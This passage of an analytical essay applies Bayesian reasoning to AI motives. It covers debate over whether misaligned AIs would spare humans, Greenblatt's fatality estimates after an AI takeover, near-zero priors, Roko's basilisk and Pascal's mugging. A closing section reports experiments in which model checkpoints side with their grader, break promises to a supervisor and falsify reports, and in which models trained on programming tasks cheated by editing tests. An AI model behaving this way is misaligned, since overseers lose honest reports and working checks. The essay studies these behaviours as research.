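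According to the argument from human history, humans are kind because of their particular history, so minds with a different history won't be. This follows only if minds are unkind by default, so that each case of kindness needs a special cause. The argument leaves that premise unstated, and Christiano doesn't see why anyone should assume it.

He points out that the causes Yudkowsky lists seem to be additive, each contributing some kindness. If one species has ten such causes, other minds probably have some of their own. A long list of causes would then suggest that kindness is easy to produce, whereas Yudkowsky takes it to show how much had to go right.

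Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose there are ten independent ways for a mind to become slightly kind, each with a 10% chance, and any one of them is enough. The chance of at least some kindness is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Now suppose that kindness requires ten independent conditions, each with a 50% chance. The chance that all of them hold is

0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%.

Each condition in the second case is five times as likely as each route in the first, yet the overall probability is hundreds of times smaller. Someone who lists the causes of human kindness still has to say whether any one of them is enough or all of them are required.

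Most of the causes of kindness that Yudkowsky and Soares mention look more like alternatives than requirements. Plenty of people without religious beliefs are kind, for example. Empathy is the best candidate for a requirement, because the other causes may only have extended a feeling that was already there. If so, the question is whether an AI could come to care about people without first feeling their pain as its own, and we can't answer it by looking at humans.

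Machine learning also has some routes that might lead to kindness and that evolution lacked. Developers train AIs in situations where being kind to people is a very good strategy, and on text by people who are often kind. Christiano finds it odd to expect such pressures to produce kindness in humans but none in AIs. These routes aren't independent, though, since nearly all of them depend on the AI acquiring a motive from behaving in a certain way.

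Christiano takes one difference more seriously. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers go on training an AI as it becomes more capable. If being kind often lowered its score, long enough training would remove the kindness. But he thinks this applies only if kindness is a disadvantage in training, and a willingness to give up a billionth of the universe would hardly ever affect a score. For the same reason, training wouldn't do much to create that willingness.

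### Greenblatt's estimate step by step

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, but he sets out more of the steps than anyone else in the dispute. All his figures are conditional on misaligned AIs having taken over.

He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, meaning they would spend between a billionth and a trillionth of their resources on it. The motive could be their own or come from trade. An AI might later meet aliens who would give it something in return for having spared us. It might also try to act as distant civilisations would want, expecting them to do the same for it, although the two could never communicate. Or it might suspect that it was in a simulation whose makers would reward it for mercy.

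He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed expensive, or be racing one another and unable to agree to slow down. They might also never get round to it, as happens with the very minor priorities of human organisations. By the chain rule, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough is

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

which he rounds to 70%.

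Greenblatt then allows for perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care much more than this, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources. That would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, and the product rises to 72%. It rises a little more because the AIs might not want rapid industrial growth at all. His final estimate is a 25% chance that growth kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

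He doesn't explain how he divides the 25%. The 15% happens to equal the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare anyone, and the other 10% could be cases in which they have such a motive but it saves only some people. The figures fit together well on that reading.

People could die in other ways, and he estimates these separately.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
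| Industrial growth | 15% | A high fraction die in another 10% of cases, and fewer in the rest |
| AIs that want to kill or alter people | 4% | Many die in another 4% of cases |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people on average, including the cases of extinction |

The figures for the takeover assume that growth hasn't already caused extinction. They are fairly low partly because human coups usually kill only a small part of the population. Several commenters objected that an AI, unlike a coup leader, wouldn't need people to rule over. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off mineral wealth need very few citizens, and that if an AI is gaining power gradually, killing people early might do nothing but provoke resistance.

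The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. If the causes are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%. Greenblatt gives "around 25%", which is a fair rounding of either figure.

For total deaths, he estimates that about 35% of people die on average in the 75% of cases without extinction. This can be checked against his other figures. Leaving out extinction, growth kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover about 21%. Deliberate killing adds about 3% if "many" means roughly 70% of people. Treating the three as independent gives about 36%. The expected share of people who die is then

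0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about 50%, as he says. The arithmetic is sound, so anyone who rejects the result has to reject one of the inputs.

Greenblatt later changed some of his estimates in the comments, giving a 35% chance that the AIs would intrinsically care enough to spare humans and a 75% chance that trade would give them a reason to. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one holding would be 84%, close to his original 85%. But the 75% assumes that the AIs care about this sort of trade and that nobody offers them more to do something else. If those conditions had a 60% chance of holding (an invented figure), the chance that trade would give the AIs a reason would fall to 45%, and the combined chance would fall to 64%.

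The two are also correlated, as he agreed. If humans who thought hard about it wouldn't bother to save another species, that would be a reason to expect both less kindness in AIs and fewer customers for rescued humans.

After these second thoughts he raised the chance that growth kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at 25%. He seems to have meant extinction from growth alone, which he had earlier put at 15%. If so, adding the other two causes brings the total to about a third. In 2023 he had also started at a third, then moved to a 20% chance that more than 99% of people would die. Each of these figures is probably uncertain by at least ten percentage points.

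### Whether slight caring buys anything

One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accused Greenblatt of confusing caring slightly about humans with giving them a small share of resources. The commenter argued that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. The commenter also noted that a billionth of everything an AI could reach might be an entire galaxy, which the AI could use for something it valued more.

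The two kinds of caring lead to different conditions. Suppose an AI can reach R galaxies and sparing humans costs a fraction c of them. If it values every galaxy equally and thinks human survival is worth v galaxies, it spares humans only if

v > cR.

If it sets aside a fixed share s of whatever it has for human survival, it spares them if

s > c.

If c is a billionth and R is a billion, an AI of the first kind has to value humanity more than a whole galaxy. The larger the universe is, the more that AI has to value humanity. The size of the universe makes no difference to an AI of the second kind.

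Greenblatt replied that he had meant the second kind, and that an AI which cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't spare us. He thinks the second kind is fairly natural, since even people who try to maximise the general good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He also asked whether humans who controlled the universe would destroy the planet of aliens who wanted to keep living there.

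His critics answered that this may be a quirk of human minds, which are bad at caring in proportion to large numbers, and that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share it. Neither side has much evidence, but the reply does change what the 85% means. It has to be the probability that an AI would want humans to live strongly enough to give up enormous gains elsewhere. The probability that it would prefer humans to live if all else were equal could be very high, but the intuition that AIs will surely care a little is much weaker support for the stronger preference.

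### Whether kindness would survive reflection

An AI that starts out slightly kind might stop being kind once it has thought about its goals. *Niceness is unnatural* gives the example of an AI that is kind only when it can see a smiling person. When it notices that it treats distant people differently, it could extend its kindness to everyone, or it could decide the kindness was a mistake and drop it.

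Oliver Habryka, another participant in the debate, made a related argument. People used to care about pleasing the spirits they believed made their crops grow. They stopped because the idea no longer made sense to them, not because they had become callous. Habryka expects that caring about "the preferences of existing weak agents" will likewise make no sense to a mind that understands the world much better than we do. He suspects that he might eventually see no reason to favour creatures living now over better ones that could exist instead.

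Christiano doubted that most humans would give up 99% of their kindness if they had longer to think. Another participant argued that an AI with even a little kindness wouldn't choose a way of reflecting if it could foresee that the result would be horrible. Habryka replied that the result would seem horrible to us but not to the AI.

Reflection makes the outcome harder to predict, but it doesn't always work against kindness. Soares's essay also describes a person who enjoys sneering at opponents but has a slight doubt about it. On reflection the person sides with the doubt, although the pleasure was much stronger. A faint concern for humans could grow in the same way. Unpredictable changes will probably make kindness less likely if an AI is already likely to be kind, but they could slightly raise the chance if it is very unlikely to be. So the argument from reflection is a reason to lower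 the estimate from 85%, but not to zero.

### Other motives of the same size

If sparing humans would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources, then a tiny motive to do something else with humans could also decide what happens to them, as Christiano says. People, for example, spend money on protecting animals but far more on eating them. One participant asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of the human taste for power over others, or for watching enemies suffer. Others suggested that it might want to restore the Earth's ecosystem or turn the planet into something more beautiful.

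An AI might also be able to satisfy a motive that involves humans more easily without them. The AI in the grader claim could keep some people alive to give it marks, but a machine that always gave full marks would need fewer resources and be more reliable.

Greenblatt thinks an AI might actively want to kill or alter people, but he gives such motives only an 8% chance of causing many deaths. One of his reasons is that an AI would probably decide on reflection that it didn't care so specifically about the humans who happen to be alive. The same reasoning seems to count against a special wish to keep those humans alive. He could answer that sparing them follows from a general respect for whatever agents exist, while a wish to harm them would have to be specific. That would justify giving the harmful motives a lower probability, but perhaps not a gap as large as the one between 8% and 85%.

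Trade has a similar problem. Some buyers might pay for humans who are alive and free, but others might prefer frozen specimens or a well-kept zoo. For this reason, one commenter put the chance that trade would save people from something like death well below 50%, and would have put it below 1% if not for doubts about their own reasoning. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for humans as death.

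### Which inputs drive the gap

Changing one of Greenblatt's inputs at a time can show where the disagreement lies. The table shows the chance, before his later adjustments, that a motive to spare humans exists and is enough. The last three rows leave out trade, so they concern the claim as originally worded.

| Inputs | Motive exists | It is enough | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt's original figures | 85% | 80% | 68% |
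| The same, with more obstacles (invented) | 85% | 50% | 43% |
| His later figure for intrinsic caring | 35% | 80% | 28% |
| The 10% in Soares's restatement | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| The 0.1% that it rules out | 0.1% | 80% | 0.08% |

Much of the discussion is about impatience, races between AIs and forgetfulness, but even a large change in their probability lowers the result by less than half. Removing trade and using the later figure for caring lowers it by more than half. The rest of the gap comes from the prior for intrinsic caring, which ranges from 35% down to almost nothing, depending on whether kindness has many possible sources or needs one particular history.

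For the claim as worded, a probability between 5% and 40% seems reasonable. The history of human kindness is a good reason to doubt that AIs will acquire kindness in the same way, but it is little evidence about whether they could acquire it in other ways. Greenblatt's 85% relies heavily on trade with beings whom nobody has observed. Anywhere in the 5% to 40% range, an AI takeover would still be extremely dangerous, and Greenblatt doesn't think that changing the estimate of expected deaths from 25% to 90%, or the reverse, should change what most people do about it.

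## When a near-zero prior is justified

The lowest probability in the last section was about 0.1%. People give some claims about AI motives far lower probabilities, such as one in a million or one in a billion. A probability that low is reasonable when the claim is one of an enormous number of equally well-supported possibilities. It is much harder to defend when it comes from a long argument that could be mistaken.

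### Zero and one in a million

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so a prior of exactly zero stays at zero regardless of the evidence. Suppose a stranger has two ordinary coins and one with heads on both sides, picks one, and tosses three heads in a row. An observer who initially thought each coin equally likely would now assign an 80% probability to the two-headed coin, while one who had ruled that coin out with a prior of zero would still be at zero after a thousand heads.

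The statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice to avoid priors of exactly 0 or 1 Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the general assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would reserve 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. He would leave perhaps one chance in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, because with a prior of 0, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change his mind. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains the rule in terms of log odds. A probability of 0 is infinitely many bits below even odds, so no finite amount of evidence can raise it.

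A prior of one in a million is only about 20 bits below even odds. The HIV test described earlier had a likelihood ratio of about 500. Two independent pieces of evidence that strong would raise a one-in-a-million claim to 20%, and a third would raise it to over 99%. But if each piece of evidence only doubled the odds, it would take twenty to reach 50%.

### One goal among a million

Yudkowsky imagines a murder in a city of a million people. There are no clues, but a detective suggests investigating Mortimer Snodgrass, since it could have been him. Yudkowsky calls this privileging the hypothesis, which means singling out one possibility for attention without evidence that favours it over the others. Later evidence tends to make the mistake worse. If a witness reports that the killer had brown hair, and Mortimer is the only brown-haired suspect anyone has named, the police may think he did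 it, although much of the city has brown hair.

Finding a true hypothesis among the alternatives takes most of the evidence needed to support it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, one of a billion boxes contains a diamond. Narrowing the search to ten boxes takes about 27 bits of evidence, and making one of the ten more likely than not takes only about four more. Someone who starts by discussing a particular box has skipped the step that requires the first 27 bits.

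A near-zero prior can be justified for a claim that picks out one goal from many equally likely ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks 10% of unaligned AIs would want above all to make as many copies as possible of some kind of object, and can list a million kinds that seem equally likely. The forecaster should then assign a probability of one in ten million to the claim that an unaligned AI would want above all to make brass doorknobs, but still 10% to the broader claim that it would want above all to make some kind of object.

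One defender of counting arguments offered odds of 999,999 to 1 that an AI would not spend its time making anime cat-girls if its goal were drawn at random, with shorter goals more likely to be drawn. His critic agreed with the general point, but suspected that the odds depended on how one wrote the goals down. The critic thought a better reason for doubt was that, given what we know about AI companies and the economy, no one is likely to train an AI for such a goal.

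Having many rivals justifies a near-zero prior for a claim only if the rivals are as well supported as the claim itself. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that if tradition has identified a place as Troy for thousands of years, archaeologists aren't picking it at random. Similarly, paperclips may deserve a higher probability than doorknobs because they are the standard example in writing about dangerous AI, and an AI could learn the idea from its training text. The grader claim is much less arbitrary. Reinforcement learning uses marks to shape an AI, so a forecaster has a reason to consider them before looking at any list of objects.

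### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko described a superintelligent AI that would be benevolent in most respects, but would punish people who had known it might exist and hadn't helped to create it. The AI would do this to make people help sooner. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a look, because only people who had heard of it would be in danger. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it on the site for several years, which made it much better known.

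The claim needs all of these assumptions:

- People build a superintelligence that cares about doing good but is willing to punish people for not having helped.
- It can find out who knew about it and didn't help, and can still reach them, or recreate them if they have died.
- People today can predict what it will do well enough for its future policy to work as a threat, although it can't yet send them a message.
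- It carries out the punishment even though nothing it does by then can change when it was built.
- Enough people give in to the threat to make the policy worthwhile.

The third and fourth assumptions are especially doubtful. According to the Alignment Forum's page on *Roko's basilisk*, some methods of decision-making could lead an agent to carry out such a threat, but the agents on both sides would need a great deal of shared information and trust, which they don't appear to have. On the last assumption, a commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* observed that nobody changes how much they invest in AI because of the basilisk. In the commenter's view, human psychology can't process threats of this kind.

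RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky as assigning "probability ~0" to a friendly AI punishing people who didn't help create it. He says he would have built a different design if he had expected one to behave that way. He also thinks rational agents ignore blackmail, so the AI would have no reason to threaten them.

If each assumption had a 10% chance given the ones before it (these figures are also invented), the claim would have a probability of one in 100,000. A forecaster who gave the third and fourth assumptions 1% each would get one in ten million.

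The basilisk hypothesis also has rivals, including its opposite. A future AI might punish the people who helped, because their haste put everyone at risk. It might punish people who gave in to threats, to discourage blackmail, or people who helped to build a competing AI. It might reward helpers and punish no one. The commenter who doubted that people respond to the threat had met two people who hoped for such a reward.

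These rivals alone don't make the basilisk very improbable, because splitting the probability equally among five possibilities would still leave it with 20%. They matter for deciding what to do, because someone who helps build the AI out of fear of one punishment exposes themselves to another. One forum user worried that the possibilities might not cancel exactly, and that obeying the basilisk might be slightly better than disobeying it. They probably don't cancel exactly, but nobody has any evidence about whether the remainder favours obedience, so assuming that it does is privileging the hypothesis again.

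### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general reason to distrust tiny probabilities. A report that calculates a one-in-a-billion risk has really calculated the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the claim and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

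Suppose an argument gives an AI motive a probability of 10^-9, but has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the motive would have a probability of 1%. The total is

10^-9 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10^-4.

The answer is about 100,000 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. In Ord and colleagues' own example, both unknown probabilities are one in a thousand, which raises the risk from one in a billion to about one in a million.

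A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on the dose. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying.

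An argument can fail in its general theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. In an argument that counts goals, the theory might be that all goals are equally likely, the model is the list of goals, and the calculation is the count. If these had, to use invented figures, a 70%, 80% and 99% chance of being adequate, the argument would be only about 55% likely to be sound. Even the 70% may be too high, given how much researchers disagree about whether to weight goals equally.

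The Large Hadron Collider is the standard example. Before it began operating, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist said in a talk that the probability of such a disaster was below 10^-40. A mistake somewhere in the physics must be far more likely than that.

One early argument that the collider was safe was that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without harm. As *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* explains, physicists later found a possible gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, while one made by the collider might not. They then reached the same conclusion with a new argument based on white dwarf stars. Adding an independent argument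 is the best remedy for the risk that one argument is flawed, since two independent arguments are less likely to fail together than either is to fail alone.

Almost any correction to a figure that is already close to zero will raise it, so an error is unlikely to have made the figure too high. By the same reasoning, a possible flaw in the argument lowers a figure close to 100%. It makes little difference to moderate figures. If the argument for the grader claim's illustrative 3% had a 5% chance of being flawed, and the claim would have a 10% chance of being true in that case, the figure would rise only to about 3.4%.

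A near-zero prior is justified for the claim that a particular person will win a lottery. If Bob has one of a billion tickets, his chance of winning is one in a billion, and that estimate holds even if we have misunderstood how the lottery works. Someone may have fixed the draw, but we have no reason to think they fixed it for Bob.

The claim that an AI would want brass doorknobs is like the claim that Bob's ticket will win the lottery. The forecaster may be quite wrong about how AIs get their goals, but the correct account is no more likely to favour doorknobs than teaspoons. However, the lottery organisers might split the jackpot among all the players, and an AI might want small amounts of many different things, including doorknobs. To keep the probability very low, the forecaster has to specify that the AI wants doorknobs above all.

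### When evidence is strong

People overcome very low priors every day. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Mark Xu describes telling someone his name. The odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are at best about one to a million. After hearing him say it, the other person would probably have bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's licence had that name on it. So hearing those two words was evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20 million, or more than 24 bits.

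Evidence can make even an extremely improbable claim probable. Suppose a friend sends you a one-megabyte file and says it records a series of coin tosses. Before you saw the file, the probability of that exact sequence was one in 2^8,000,000. If you trust your friend, you now think the coin probably did land in that sequence.

Several readers thought Xu's example made strong evidence seem too easy to find. One pointed out that if one person in a thousand carried a perfectly forged licence, inspecting licences could never make you more than 99.9% sure of anyone's name. Evidence can quickly make a nearly impossible claim likely, but making a likely claim almost certain is much harder.

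Another reader cited the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between unlikely claims and "fishy" ones. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet we readily believe someone who reports an ordinary-looking order. We doubt someone who claims to have shuffled a pack into perfect order, because another good explanation is that nobody shuffled it.

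*Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's essay, has an example closer to the problem with AI. Someone asks the writer whether he is evil, and he says no. If the odds that a person is evil start at 1:10, the answer might lower them to 1:20, which is only one bit of evidence, because evil people would also say no. Similarly, both an aligned AI and a schemer would say they want to help. A stranger called John, however, has little reason to claim to be Mark Xu.

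### Friendly and hostile goals

According to one online argument, the chance that a superintelligence would have the right goals is below one in a million, because the space of possible goals is huge and the correct goal is probably odd and peculiar to humans. A commenter thought this too low for an AI that people had trained, since training might produce goals that correlate with what it rewards, which in turn should correlate with human values. The commenter still thought the chance of a good result was no higher than one in ten.

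The defender of counting arguments mentioned above suggested that a random superintelligent network might have a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly. He meant the number only as an illustrative starting point, before any adjustment for training. Applying it directly to a trained system would be a mistake, because that would require near-certainty that training makes no difference. If that assumption had a 1% chance of being wrong, and a trained AI would then have a 1% chance of being friendly, its overall chance of being friendly would again be about 10^-4, whether the starting figure was 10^-9 or 10^-9999.

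Raising a prior of 1 in 10^9999 to even odds takes about 33,000 bits of information, or about four kilobytes. Companies train their models on far more text than that, so the text contains more than enough information to pick out a very specific goal. But we can't determine from the size of the space of goals whether training uses that information to set the AI's goals.

People who assign a near-zero probability to hostile goals face the same problem. They might argue that companies train AI to be helpful, that existing models are polite, and that nobody wants a dangerous product. Suppose they conclude that the probability of an advanced AI wanting to take control from people is one in a million. If their argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the probability would be 5% in that case, the overall probability is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times their figure. The politeness of existing models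 adds little support, because a hostile AI could also be polite, just as it could answer "no" to "are you evil?"

How low the prior can reasonably be also depends on what "hostile" means. Hating humans is a fairly specific final goal, although its presence in human writing makes it less arbitrary than wanting doorknobs. Willingness to push humans aside is compatible with a great many goals, and a near-zero prior would require good reasons to rule out all of them. "Friendly" has a similar range, from having exactly the right values to slightly preferring to leave people alive. Arguments that the right values are rare therefore do little to support a near-zero prior that an AI would spare humans.

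### Who has to prove their case

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected to people treating a low probability of disaster as the cautious estimate that others must argue against. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI at between 1% and 10%. The commenter believed that most specialists would have given more than 10%, and that uncertainty should have widened the range rather than kept it low.

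Carlsmith agreed that the higher estimates matter more when people decide what to prepare for. But he wanted to keep that decision separate from his best guess, because someone can also exaggerate a risk to be on the safe side.

Kokotajlo has argued that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to turn out well by default. He gives the example of a particular map of the most distant Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way. We can be very confident that the map is wrong, because the planet could look so many other ways. This holds even if the map shows the Earth, the one planet of that size whose surface we know well. He thinks early work on the space of possible minds gave a similar reason to doubt that AI would be safe by default, though perhaps a weaker one.

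Kokotajlo's opponent replied that nobody understands the space of goals well enough to say that all but a tiny region leads to disaster. He also thought the argument was circular, because Kokotajlo seemed to assume that AIs will have unlimited goals about the state of the world and then conclude that limited goals are hard to get. Kokotajlo didn't think he was assuming this, but admitted there was a good chance he was wrong. He was also glad that researchers were moving away from arguments about the burden of proof and trying to understand how AIs get their goals.

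A near-zero prior is reasonable for the claim that an unseen planet matches one fully detailed map, because a huge number of other maps are possible. The same reasoning applies to the claim that an AI would want to make doorknobs. It works badly for a claim such as "the planet has oceans", which is true of a huge number of maps and depends on how planets form. "AI will be fine" could be either kind of claim. If only one exact set of values is safe, it is like the detailed map. If any AI that obeys instructions and avoids seizing power is safe, it is more like the claim about oceans. Developers are also at least trying to make AI safe, whereas nobody designs a planet to match a map.

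Someone who assigns a probability of 10^-6 to an unaligned AI having friendly goals is claiming about 20 bits of knowledge, and so is someone who assigns 10^-6 to hostile goals. Each should be able to say where that knowledge comes from, so neither can settle the question by putting the burden of proof on the other.

### How low probabilities have fared

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters, people with very good records of forecasting general questions, and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity. They spent four months trying to persuade one another. The experts estimated a much higher risk that AI would cause human extinction, but the superforecasters hardly changed their own estimates.

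The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Four of them concerned tests of AI, and the table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
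| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would do badly on all of them. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about some climate technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between forecasters' accuracy and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

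The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later study of 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If a sceptic who started at 0.12% allowed a 5% chance that the concerned group's reasoning was right, their estimate would rise to about 1.1%. Some sceptics may already have made an allowance like this, in which case they shouldn't make it again.

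In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of recent forecasts in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics in 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

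All these scores concern how fast AI improved. They matter for a forecaster who thought catastrophe unlikely because powerful AI was a long way off. They are almost no evidence about which motives an unaligned AI would have, and no tournament has yet resolved a question about that. They do show that well-informed people can easily give a few per cent to something that then happens, so anyone should hesitate before assigning a probability of one in a million.

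### Pascal's mugging

A tiny probability can still seem important if the stakes are large enough. Suppose a stranger asks you for $5 and says that otherwise he will use secret powers to kill 10^15 people. If you give this a probability of 10^-12, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, which seems well worth $5 to prevent. If you still refuse, he can raise the number to 10^20, and the expected loss will increase as long as the number grows faster than your probability shrinks. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that the chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God, although the mugger's threat is finite.

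Large stakes don't make a claim more likely. A liar can threaten to kill 10^20 people as easily as ten. Likewise, a worse punishment from the basilisk gives us no further reason to think that an AI would inflict it. The stakes do affect how much trouble we should take over a small probability. Ord and colleagues note that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same extra chance of a house fire doesn't.

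Several ways of dealing with the mugger have been proposed, and all have drawbacks. We could put an upper limit on how much any outcome matters, but then saving more lives would eventually count for almost nothing. We could ignore every probability below some threshold, but the threshold would be arbitrary, and someone could get a real danger ignored by dividing it into versions that each fall below it.

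The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty on the prior that grows with the number of people at stake. Very few people can ever decide the fate of 10^20 others, so the prior that you are one of them should be around 10^-20 or lower. This stops the mugger from gaining anything by naming a larger number. The penalty would also make you very slow to believe good evidence if you were in that position.

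A simpler reply is to consider the opposite possibility. The stranger might be testing whether people give in to threats, and might kill everyone if you pay. If no evidence favours one story over the other, you have no clear reason to hand over the money.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that concern about AI disaster is not a case of Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities people give for it are very far from tiny. Carlsmith's original 5% fits that description, and even the sceptics' 0.12% is more than one in a thousand, a level of risk that people take seriously in medicine and aviation. The same argument doesn't apply to the basilisk, because there is little reason to take it seriously except the size of the threat.

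## Updating the figure on evidence from training and experiments

The grader claim's illustrative prior of 3% is about five bits below even odds, so a few good pieces of evidence could make it likely. Researchers now run experiments on real models that bear on parts of the claim. To use a result, a forecaster has to estimate how probable it would be under each rival motive, because a finding that sounds alarming or reassuring may be equally probable under all of them.

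### What each motive predicts

In work presented in 2022, Langosco and colleagues, who trained the coin agent, also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the top right corner, so "find the cheese" and "go to the corner" earned the same reward. The inductive bias of the training process determined which one the agent learned. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent usually went to the corner.

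An agent that wanted cheese would seldom go to the corner, and one that wanted the corner nearly always would, so the result is strong evidence for the second motive over the first. An agent that wanted reward, and knew where it came from, would also have gone to the cheese. But this agent was probably too simple to have any concept of reward, so the result is weak evidence about whether a language model would come to want reward.

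When there are several rivals, the likelihood ratio depends on all of them. The probability of evidence E if a claim H is false is an average over the rivals, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(E given not H) = sum over rivals of P(rival given not H) × P(E given rival).

A result can therefore be strong evidence against one rival hypothesis and still barely raise the probability of the grader claim, if the other rivals predict the result as well as the grader claim does. That probability is also conditional on the AI being unaligned. The rivals don't include the hypothesis that the AI has the goals its developers intended, so evidence against that hypothesis doesn't by itself make the grader claim more likely.

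### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish a language model that does what users or developers want from one that does what its grader rewards. The two behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users or developers want, so the researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, changed what the model believed about the grader.

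They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one style of programming (single quotation marks, say) and users prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences. None of the documents were meant to show an AI acting on anyone's preference, so that the model would have nothing to imitate. The measure is

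gap = rate of a style when the grader likes it and users don't − rate when users like it and the grader doesn't.

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Simply telling a model what the grader wants is less reliable, because the model may suspect a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 suspected a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. The researchers also found that they had to change a model's beliefs about two parties at once. In an early trial, they taught a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that European law required a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

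Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved versions (checkpoints) from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model, all from before any safety training. On average over 14 programming tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Results changed much less in contests that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results on the other two were mixed.

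Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

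The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. A test in which the model could falsify official reports showed a similar pattern. The 68 measures how much a belief changed the model's behaviour, so it is not a likelihood ratio for reward-seeking. That ratio depends on how often models with other motives would show a change that large.

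The researchers also tried the method on three models they had trained themselves, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly toward the grader. Redwood Research supplied two more models that it had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one measure of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points before the training to 86 after it for the first model, and from 2 to 15 for the second.

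### What the result leaves open

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it thinks its grader wants. But a schemer would also do what the grader wants, to avoid retraining or gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include wanting good marks either as a final goal or as a means to power, and their method can't distinguish the two. The likelihood ratio between these hypotheses is therefore close to 1.

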